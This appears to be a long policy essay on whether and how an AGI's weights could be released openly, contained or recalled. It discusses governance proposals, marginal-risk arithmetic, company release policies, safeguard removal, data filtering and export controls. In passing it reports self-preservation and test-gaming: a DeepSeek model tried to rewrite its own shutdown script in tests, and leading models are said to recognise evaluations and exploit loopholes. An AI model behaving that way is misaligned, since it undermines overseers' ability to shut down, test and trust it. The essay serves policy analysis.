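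Bengio takes the problem more directly. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he grants that open weights help to share power. But he doubts that they share enough of it, because modifying a model takes expertise and training the next one takes more computing power than most organisations will ever have. He would rather put the few organisations that can build an AGI under public control:

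- Democratically chosen governments, and not chief executives, would decide which systems are too dangerous to publish.
- Company boards would include independent scientists and representatives of civil society and the international community.
- Developers would have to be open about what their systems can do, though not about how to build them.
- Trusted researchers could inspect the code, with technical measures to stop them from taking it away.

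Most of this would require new laws, and it only works if the government is accountable. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June showed how quickly a government can stop a closed model, which will not reassure people who fear governments more than companies.

Supporters of closure can add that, since nobody could recall a published AGI, it makes sense to wait when the evidence is unclear. However, a company could use its lead during the wait to put itself beyond the reach of courts and voters, and the rest of the world might not be able to reverse that either.

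National oversight doesn't cover an AGI built in another country, so Bengio also wants treaties. In April 2026 he said that Mythos showed how urgently the world needs international cooperation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*). He argues in his 2024 essay that a treaty will work only if countries share an interest in it and can check that the others are complying. Checking is difficult because software is easy to change and hide. Advanced chips are easier to track because few companies make them, and Bengio suggests designing them to run only code approved by an authority that the countries choose together. He admits that this could fail if training became much cheaper. It would also do little about an AGI whose weights had already leaked, since using or fine-tuning it wouldn't require the newest chips.

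Aguirre proposes not building an AGI that people can't control. He would support this with strict liability for developers, enforced security standards and tracking of powerful chips, and he thinks that only a deliberate international effort could build an AGI safely. This is the only option that avoids both a release and a monopoly, but it needs the agreement of nearly everyone able to build an AGI. Lambert doubts that restrictions can hold for long. He expects open models to pass every important threshold eventually, regardless of the law, and worries that heavy regulation would lull people into neglecting their defences. Bengio responds to this kind of argument by saying that even lowering the probability of a catastrophe would be worthwhile.

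## The case for deciding by tests and timing

People who would decide case by case think neither openness nor closure is right in itself. The same model could be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable a few years later, once society is better prepared.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early version of this case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They were writing about models that do a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better, which is close to describing an AGI. They accepted that, until then, openly releasing most software and AI had done far more good than harm. But they expected some highly capable models to be too risky to publish, "at least initially", and thought those models might become safe to publish as safety techniques improved and society became more resilient. In the meantime, developers could provide some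 of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving researchers and auditors special access.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took a similar position in July 2026 in a company post replying to the industry letter on open weights. He denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban on open models. US officials were reportedly considering stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models. Amodei thought this would do nothing about misuse, because the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He wrote that whether open models are more dangerous should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

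Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit from a test that open models tend to fail, although its own models would have to take the test too. Amodei doesn't say which test results should stop a release, and deciding that is most of the difficulty.

### Marginal risk

Evaluators can judge a test result by the model's marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with it beyond what they can already do with other models and tools. For example, a model's ability to explain how to pick a lock adds almost no risk, because videos already teach this.

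OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. On a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which anyone could already download, did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some new biological capability, and went ahead. It had also fine-tuned versions of the model to be as harmful as possible, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability.

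How much risk a release adds depends heavily on the baseline. A model may add little to what people can do with closed services but a lot to what they can do without being monitored. The first AGI would have no equal, so nearly all the harm it made possible would count as added risk. If four other developers had already released an AGI openly, a fifth could truthfully report that its own added almost no risk.

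### A worked example

Suppose a developer has built a powerful model and can publish it now or wait six months to find out whether it is dangerous. Publishing now brings a benefit *B*. The model is dangerous with probability *p*, in which case publishing it causes a loss *L*. If the developer waits, somebody else publishes an equivalent model with probability *q*.

If the developer publishes now, the expected result is *B* − *pL*. If it waits, it gives up *B*, and the loss still happens if the model is dangerous and somebody else publishes, so the expected result is −*pqL*. Publishing now is better when

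*B* > *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

The right-hand side is the expected harm that this particular release adds. With *B* = 1, *p* = 0.05 and *L* = 100, the decision depends on *q*:

| Chance that somebody else publishes (*q*) | Expected harm added | Benefit | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | No difference |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | Publish |

This calculation assumes that six months is long enough to learn for certain whether the model is dangerous, and that the developer would never publish it if it was. It also assumes that a second release of an equal model does no extra harm, that the developer's decision has no effect on *q*, and that a 5% chance of losing 100 is as bad as losing 5 for certain. The last assumption is hard to accept for an AGI, because some losses might be permanent. The loss could also be much larger. If *L* were 1,000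 and the benefit stayed the same, publishing would make sense only if *q* was above 0.98.

A less obvious assumption concerns the benefit. The formula treats *B* as lost whenever the developer waits, even if a rival publishes an equal model in the meantime. That is reasonable if *B* means the developer's own customers and reputation. But if it means the public's benefit from having the model early, the public would get that from the rival. The developer's release would then add only (1 − *q*)*B*, and the condition becomes

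(1 − *q*)*B* > *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

The (1 − *q*) cancels, leaving *B* > *pL*. With the numbers above, waiting is now better at every value of *q* below 1. So a developer who says that somebody else will publish anyway may have a good commercial reason to go first, but a much weaker public-interest one.

In the example, testing changes *p* and better defences reduce *L*. Suppose nobody else is going to publish, and the developer has a test that never raises a false alarm but misses some dangerous models. Publishing a model that passes is worthwhile if the test catches more than about 81% of dangerous models, because the chance that a passing model is dangerous then drops below 1%. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the test would have to catch just over 98%. Publishing would also be worthwhile without any test if defences cut the loss from 100 to below 20.

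### When every developer makes the same calculation

Suppose two developers have equal models, and each thinks the other is 90% likely to publish. Each calculates that its own release adds an expected harm of 0.5, and publishes. Together they have taken responsibility for an expected harm of 1, when the true figure is 5. Their predictions also came true partly because both acted on them. If they could have made a binding agreement to wait, *q* would have been zero and both would have waited.

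Something similar can happen over a series of releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable. If twenty releases each add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, together they add ten. A developer that compares its model only with the best one already available won't notice the total, because each release becomes the baseline for the next.

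Developers already disagree about what is safe to publish, so *q* is often high. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives an example from the spring of 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. That May, DeepSeek published an update of its open model R1, and the update later beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common standard for checking.

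Two of Amodei's proposals would reduce *q*. The first is testing rules that cover everybody, which would make it harder for a rival to publish a dangerous model. The second is for the US to stop selling advanced chips to China. He wants this mainly for military reasons, but partly because fewer powerful models would then come from developers beyond the reach of US law. Ending chip sales would also leave AGI in fewer hands, which is what supporters of release object to.

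### A framework for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.ai tried to set out how a developer should make the decision in the framework they published in November 2026. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and who can oversee them.
- **Threat source:** who might cause harm, from ordinary users who copy published tricks to groups with resources like those of an AI company.
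- **Enabling capability:** what the model could do after a well-resourced group had fine-tuned it for harm.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society could withstand the harm and recover.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together outpace the fourth. The framework has no formula for this and leaves it to the developer's overall judgement.

The thresholds are stricter for open models because an ability that is tolerable in a closed model can be too dangerous once the developer gives up the controls that limit some of the risk. Developers also have to test the most dangerous version that somebody could make from the weights, since one professional team could remove the safeguards and post the result for everybody.

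The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. It can publish a green-zone model with ordinary precautions, should restrict access to a yellow-zone model or release it in stages, and must suspend the release of a red-zone model.

Özcan and colleagues describe some of these middle options. A developer could let only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank does with medical data, or let people experiment with the model in a closed environment without giving them a copy. The second option is much safer for an AGI, because one careless or dishonest researcher with a copy could turn a restricted release into an open one, as somebody did with the first LLaMA. Özcan and colleagues concede that some models may never be safe enough for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

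Tse and colleagues note that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the resilience of the society that receives it. This is a weakness when the framework is applied to an open AGI, because every society would receive the model at once. A country with good vaccine factories and well-defended networks might be ready for an AGI years before its neighbours, but developers there would be deciding for the neighbours too.

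The framework's other weakness is that its list of risks from open release leaves out loss of control. Its writers found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. That may be reasonable for current models, but it leaves out Aguirre's main worry, that copies of an AGI would act on their own.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

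On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its release policy. The company says it remains committed to open weights but will no longer publish every model automatically. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), it rates each model separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek could therefore restrict a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at hacking.

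ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the three tiers and their conditions:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Comparison with "red lines" for unacceptable danger, safety measures, tests without outside filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
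| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Evidence of a safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek approves hosting and publication separately, so it could offer a model as a service and still withhold the weights. Before publishing any weights, it has to test the model without the filters it runs on its own servers, because those filters don't come with the download. In tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

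All three tiers depend on what other companies have done. If DeepSeek built the first AGI, the model would almost certainly fall into L3, and the company would have to show that it was safely below the red lines. If another company had already published a slightly better AGI, DeepSeek's would fall into L1, and DeepSeek could release it after a standard evaluation. This is marginal-risk reasoning written into a company's rules, and the risk can build up in the same way. DeepSeek seems aware of the problem. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) explains that its evaluators have to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. But the published tiers don't make a high cumulative figure a reason to withhold an L1 model.

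The policy also requires a lot of trust in DeepSeek. The company relies on expert judgement, sets no numerical limits, and hasn't promised to publish its analysis of the safety margin. The committee has at least seven members, who come from the company's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams, though it can invite outside experts. 刘 (2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*) writes that it remains to be seen whether companies will strictly keep such voluntary promises, especially when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

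DeepSeek's record gives some grounds for doubt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized the company over an earlier model, V3.2, arguing that the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous but that this was no reason to skip safety testing.

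It is unclear whether the new policy is in force. By 4 December the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), and accounts of it relied on copies readers had saved.

### What a delay buys

Z.ai had already faced a decision of this kind. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights for about two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws (reported that day in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). Z.ai first let vetted security partners try the model in controlled settings, then widened access through the API, and finally published the weights.

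During a delay like this, the developer can still retrain the model, publish a weaker version or cancel the release if a test result is bad. It can also watch how people use the model through the API and close accounts. Defenders also get a head start. Z.ai offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs so that their maintainers could fix them.

However, Z.ai announced the length of the delay before its partners had finished testing, so the two weeks look more like a head start for defenders than time to decide whether to publish. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for finding exploits and have set no end date for this requirement.

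How long a delay needs to be depends on the danger. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within days, although a small hospital may take months to install the fix. Amodei points out in his Anthropic post that defending people against a new pandemic virus would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. For an AGI that could help make such a virus, a two-week delay would allow more testing but almost no preparation.

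A developer acting alone can't delay open AGI that long. If open models stay three to eight months behind closed ones, somebody else could openly release an AGI about that many months after the first company builds one. Longer delays would need an agreement or a law.

Besides losing the benefit counted in the worked example, waiting gives the developer the unchecked power that Howard and Zuckerberg warn about, because it has an AGI that the public lacks while the weights stay private. Giving outside institutions early access would help, but the developer would choose which ones.

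### What tests can settle

Testing a model before release is better than finding out what it can do afterwards. People did not discover that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, could generate child sexual abuse material until after its release. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate, as Transformer notes.

But a test that finds nothing is hard to interpret. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang reports that in the same month, even after extensive evaluation, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. The company added that it might soon be impossible to get a clear answer about its next threshold.

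This will probably get harder as models approach AGI. Tse and colleagues report that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers also have to guess how other people will later change and use the weights, with fine-tuning methods and tools that may not exist yet. In the worked example, the developer needs to know whether its test catches 81% or 98% of dangerous models, but nobody has tested enough dangerous AGIs to measure that rate.

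People who agree that tests should decide can therefore still disagree about whether to release an AGI that passes them. Brooks, who wants governments to permit open models by default and discount low-confidence estimates of catastrophe, would have a strong reason to allow the release. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only when there is credible evidence that developers and others can effectively reduce the risks, and passing unreliable tests might not count as such evidence. If Krueger is right, a strict version of their rule could keep an AGI closed indefinitely. Better defences offer a way to avoid this, because they would limit the damage even if the tests had missed something.

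### Making the tests compulsory

The EU AI Act goes some way towards requiring tests. It exempts free and open-source models from some of its documentation rules, but not if they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable general-purpose models that would almost certainly include an AGI. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the rules, developers of open models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, track and report serious incidents, and protect them against cyberattacks. Anyone who significantly changes such a model's abilities or risks can become responsible for it as its provider.

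The Act doesn't prohibit publishing the weights of these models. Its voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers comply, acknowledges that they can't easily monitor an open model after release. It therefore puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will build on the model. Reporting an incident is also less useful than for a closed model, because the developer can't correct copies people already have.

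According to Zhang, official bodies in Britain and the United States recognise that withholding weights is one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to require it. Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, so China's government would have to take part. He considers this possible, at least for biological weapons, because they would endanger China too.

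## Can a release be undone?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. It can't withdraw its open model gpt-oss in the same way, and people were downloading that model over 3 million times a month by early 2026. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to explain that a developer who publishes weights gives up the ability to take a model back.

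Undoing the release of an AGI could mean deleting every copy, restoring the safeguards that users had removed, or making the AGI's abilities unavailable again. It could also mean ending society's dependence on the AGI, which might be hard even if nobody still had a copy. A government could probably get the AGI removed from most major websites, but the people most determined to misuse it would keep their copies.

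### Deleting every copy

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If an AGI were that size and each weight took up 4 bits, the file would be 1.4 terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. Downloading it would take just over three hours at 1 gigabit per second, a speed available in many homes. A server with a connection ten times as fast would need 19 minutes, so a developer that changed its mind would have to act within minutes to stop the first complete copies.

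Suppose *n* copies exist and the authorities have probability *d* of deleting each one. If the deletions are independent, the chance that no copy survives is *dⁿ*.

| Copies | Chance of deleting each | Copies left, on average | Chance that none is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 10 | 0.005% |

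If the authorities have a 99% chance of eliminating each copy of an AGI, their chance of eliminating all 1,000 copies is about 1 in 23,000. With ten copies they would probably succeed, which is one argument for giving an AGI to a few laboratories before giving it to everyone.

The independence assumption makes deletion look harder in some ways and easier in others. When a site such as Hugging Face removes a model, everyone who relied on that site loses access at once. But a search would also prompt some people to hide their copies, and a single holder beyond the authorities' reach makes complete deletion impossible. The remaining copies could also multiply. If ten were left and everyone who had one passed it to one new person a day, there would be over 1,000 within a week. Nobody would know when every copy was gone, because researchers already struggle to track where open models go.

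Meta tried to contain its first LLaMA model after it leaked in 2023. On 3 March, a week after Meta announced the model, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The security news site CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through various torrents. In a torrent, people who download a file also send pieces of it to each other, so there is no central server to shut down.

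On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to take down the copies on its site. Two weeks later it sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing code, about a script that fetched the weights from elsewhere. Both sites complied, but the torrents didn't depend on either site. That July, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, which left little reason to keep trying to remove copies of an older, weaker model.

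A government alarmed by an AGI would have powers that Meta lacked, such as police raids and sanctions, so the LLaMA leak doesn't show how a more serious effort to undo a release would go. But far more people would want an AGI than wanted LLaMA, and some of them would work for other governments.

Takedowns still make a model harder to find, which deters casual users and most companies. They have to continue, because people upload modified copies under new names, and Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites can struggle to find the models that break their rules. Researchers are working on tools that infer from a model's weights which earlier model it came from, and on watermarks, identifying patterns hidden in the weights. Tse and colleagues say determined people can defeat both. Neither would help find a copy on a private computer.

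Licence terms are less effective. They let the developer sue someone who breaks them, but only if it can identify the person and a court accepts the licence. The MIT licence, which Z.ai chose for GLM-5.2, lets anyone copy the model and pass it on, and has no clause for withdrawing that permission. When a licence is stricter, people who upload modified versions of the model don't reliably carry over its restrictions.

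### Releases with an off switch

A developer might avoid the problem by letting people have most of a model without the means to run it independently. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways to do this:

- **Split deployment:** the user runs some layers of the model and the developer runs the rest. The developer can stop at any time. However, the two computers have to exchange data for every piece of text the model produces, which is slow, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers.
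- **Hardware locking:** the model runs only on particular secure chips. Few people have such chips, and it is unclear whether the scheme would be practical.
- **Homomorphic encryption:** the developer publishes the model in encrypted form and has to encrypt each input before the model can process it. Existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, so Kimi K3 is at least tens of thousands of times too big.

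None of these is an open release in the usual sense. The developer can undo them only because users still need its permission, a requirement that supporters of open release want to remove. They might be useful as a trial period before full publication.

### Why people can remove safeguards

Developers usually add safeguards late in training, after the model has learned chemistry, biology and programming. Safety training mostly teaches it when to refuse. Refusals and filters "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model", as Anthropic puts it. Further training can therefore bring the knowledge back into use without teaching it again. Filters are even easier to remove, because they are separate programs that the user can choose not to run.

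Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A hospital that fine-tuned an AGI on its terminology might therefore make it less safe without noticing.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face hosted thousands of versions of open models whose safeguards people had deliberately removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. Nobody has to switch to a repaired model, so protection depends on how hard the original safeguards are to remove, which researchers call tamper resistance.

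Removing safeguards would matter more for an AGI than for current models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing them increases dangerous abilities more in larger models.

One approach is unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes that current unlearning methods fail after just a few steps of hostile fine-tuning, each step being one adjustment of the weights after processing a small batch of text. It explains that the way models are organised prevents a single ability from being removed cleanly.

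Some methods look much better than this in the papers that introduce them. Casper and colleagues write that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training, but that the best defences have lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts examples and the other counts steps. *TamperBench* (2026) points out that papers also use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success, and offers a common set of tests. Few developers had used any such test by early 2026. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release.

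### Leaving the knowledge out

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers listed terms that appear in papers on dangerous biology and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, or 8% to 9% of the main training data. A milder version used a small AI model to check flagged documents in the last part of training and kept those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

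The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to bioweapons but not itself dangerous. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those earlier defences, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

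The researchers say 10,000 steps isn't a lot, because anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material may be harder to get. The documents and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to produce, and the documents covered only fairly harmless topics. That sort of expense would deter an individual much more than a government.

Filtering also removes some knowledge that scientists need. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The method adds small groups of extra neurons, called modules, throughout the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, most of what it learns goes into the virology module, and deleting the module afterwards removes most of that knowledge. A developer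 could then publish an AGI without the module and give vetted laboratories access to a complete version.

The team tried this on a model with 800 million weights. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training the model on that subject, and the model remained resistant when the researchers fine-tuned it to recover the knowledge. For comparison, they also tested an unlearning method, and fine-tuning restored almost all the knowledge it had been used to remove.

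In further tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the modular method worked nearly as well as filtering with a fifth of the training compute, because one training run could replace five. It beat filtering when the researchers left half the training data unlabelled, a realistic problem when sorting billions of documents. Encouragingly, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject, but they still retained more knowledge of it than smaller models did. An AGI without its virology module might therefore contain more knowledge of virology than a small model that had kept its own.

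Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary. They haven't yet worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions, and their largest model was about 560 times smaller than Kimi K3. Anthropic hasn't used the work in any model it sells.

### Would filtering work on an AGI?

An AGI could look up information that its developer had left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still answer a question when given a passage containing the answer. Combining filtering with another defence helped, but no combination withstood all of the researchers' attacks.

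Casper and colleagues note that a model that only retrieves a document adds little, since the user could have found it anyway. This is less reassuring for an AGI, which could work out the implications of a difficult paper and explain them to someone who couldn't follow it. Still, human experts are better than novices at searching the literature of their own field, so an AGI that had never learned virology might be noticeably worse at searching the virology literature. They didn't know of anyone who had tested this on large models.

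Even if dangerous facts are filtered out of its training data, a model might work them out from harmless ones. An AGI with a good grasp of general biology could presumably fill some gaps by reasoning, and filtering out enough biology to prevent this might make it useless for medical research. Cybersecurity is harder still, because attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge. Removing everything useful for hacking would leave a model that programs poorly and might no longer count as an AGI.

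Filtering training data seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to trick afterwards, and O'Brien and colleagues found no consistent improvement in those models' resistance to fine-tuning. So there is little reason to expect filtering to make an AGI's honesty or obedience hard to train away. Filtering out virology papers would also do little to address Aguirre's worry that a released AGI would act against people on its own.

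These methods could still help. An AGI that was hard to train to do a virologist's work would be safer to publish than one that could already do it, particularly if the alternative was an unfiltered release by somebody else. But Casper and colleagues think that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and fine-tuning, so developers can at most hope to make this require more of both.

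### Containing a published model

Even if nobody can delete a released AGI or lock its safeguards in place, governments might still be able to make it hard to use. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published in Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still help if governments apply them "at the right chokepoints". The obvious candidates are hosting sites, cloud companies and the supply of advanced chips.

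Tse and colleagues think the main way to control a model after its release is through the sites that distribute it and the companies that deploy it. The sites could check who was downloading an AGI, or refuse to carry it. The United States could put a lot of pressure on them. In September 2026, Lawfare described a debate over making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that sanctions were "on the table". Companies with American customers would probably comply with such a law quickly. It would have much less effect on a Chinese site such as ModelScope, and hardly any on a torrent.

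Cloud companies matter because many people would need to rent servers to run an AGI. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argues that the American debate puts too much weight on denying rivals chips and too little on cloud services, identity checks and monitoring. A cloud company knows who is paying and can close an account, but it doesn't normally inspect what its customers run. To recognise an AGI that somebody had renamed or modified, it would have to inspect every customer's private work.

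Restricting chips could limit how many copies run at once, and therefore how much work they do, but it wouldn't affect the chips people already own. Bengio's proposal for chips that run only approved code has the same limitation, since replacing existing chips would take years. If an AGI needed a data centre, these controls could prevent most people from running it for a while. They would achieve much less if it ran on a pair of desktop computers, as Muse Spark Open does.

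All three controls restrict law-abiding people most. A bank would stop using a banned AGI the day the ban took effect, while a criminal group with its own servers could keep using it. Containment therefore works better against widespread casual misuse than against a few capable attackers. Reducing the number of users by 99% would give a government little protection against a single engineered pandemic.

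Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist interviewed by Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, doubts that American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading. An article on the legal and policy site Just Security takes a similar view, although it says export controls may buy time. Another article on the site points out that controls on open models would do little about misuse at home and would require identity checks, which it says would destroy the core of open access.

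### The exemption for public technology

Export rules tend to exempt published technology. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on exporting model weights, which the Trump administration later dropped, also exempted published weights. Under that rule, a company could have needed a licence to send a closed model to one foreign customer, but not to publish a model worldwide.

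The exemption makes sense for models that are already public, since a licence requirement can't take a file away from foreigners who have it. A government relying on export law to control an AGI would therefore have to act before the weights were published. The Chinese draft could allow this, because it exempts only what is already public and proposes simplified licences for other exports of open-source technology. If Beijing required such a licence for the first release of an AGI's weights, it could refuse to grant one.

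The events of June 2026 show that a closed model is easier to withdraw than an open one. When the Commerce Department issued its order on 12 June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, advertising that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware, according to Lawfare. On 14 June, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. An order to delete Qwen would now also have to cover Rio's model and the many thousands of other versions people have made.

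### Whether newer models make an old release harmless

Perhaps nobody would need to recall an AGI if better ones soon replaced it. Defenders could use a newer system to find and fix the flaws that the old one could exploit. In cybersecurity this could make an old AGI much less dangerous within a few years, at least to organisations that keep their software up to date.

A newer, better AGI does less to reduce dangers that don't depend on having the most capable system. If an AGI can help somebody make a pandemic virus, it can still do so after a better one comes out. The risk falls only when society has better vaccines, stricter checks on DNA orders or some other defence, and a newer AGI would help only by speeding up those defences.

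Old models can also improve. Casper and colleagues warn of "capability overhangs", abilities that a model has but nobody has yet brought out. They cite work in which a little fine-tuning and more time to reason raised a model's performance well above what its developer had advertised. Hanna Foerster, a computer science student at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on its own. People will keep improving that software, and they can use it with old weights.

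Even if the authorities deleted every copy of the first open AGI, other developers might have published equally capable systems in the meantime, as the current lag of several months suggests. The deletion would then achieve almost nothing unless the authorities also withdrew every other system at that level and stopped anyone from training another. An early recall would do the most good if the developer was years ahead of everyone else.

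### Whether anyone can recall a closed AGI

A company can withdraw a closed AGI only if nobody else has the weights. It can stop the service, as Anthropic did in June, and start it again with better safeguards. But a thief with a copy of the weights wouldn't be affected.

The chance of theft also grows over time. If a developer had, for illustration, a 5% chance each year of having its AGI's weights stolen, the chance over five years would be about 23%. If five developers had equally capable AGIs and each ran the same risk, the chance of at least one theft in those five years would be about 72%. Better security that cut each developer's yearly risk to 1% would lower this to about 22%. Closed weights can therefore be recalled for now, but how long that lasts depends on the least careful company that has an AGI.

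Even so, a theft is usually easier to contain than a release. A spy agency would probably keep a stolen AGI to itself, so there might be two or three copies instead of thousands. Other governments could threaten or bargain with the thief, which they can't do with an unknown number of anonymous downloaders. If the thief published the weights, the theft would be as hard to contain as a release.

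## Who could use it, and for what?

A copy of a released AGI is useful only to somebody with the computers to run it. A model the size of Kimi K3 would fit on a portable drive, but very few people have the hardware at home to do useful work with it.

### The hardware

To produce text at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory. Data centres do this with accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic that AI models need. One widely used type, Nvidia's H200, has 141 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, so a user would need at least ten H200s to hold them. In practice the user would need more, because ten would leave only 10 gigabytes for working memory, which stores data about the text being processed.

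The actual file is also a little larger, at about 1.56 terabytes according to AMD (2026), and would take twelve H200s. Fewer chips are needed if each has more memory, and AMD ran the model on eight of its own MI355X accelerators. For a service with many users, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to the hosting company Northflank.

Smaller models need far less:

| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | Hardware that could hold them |
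| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | Most laptops |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22 billion | 11 GB | A laptop with 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | An Apple desktop computer with 128 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Ten H200 accelerators |

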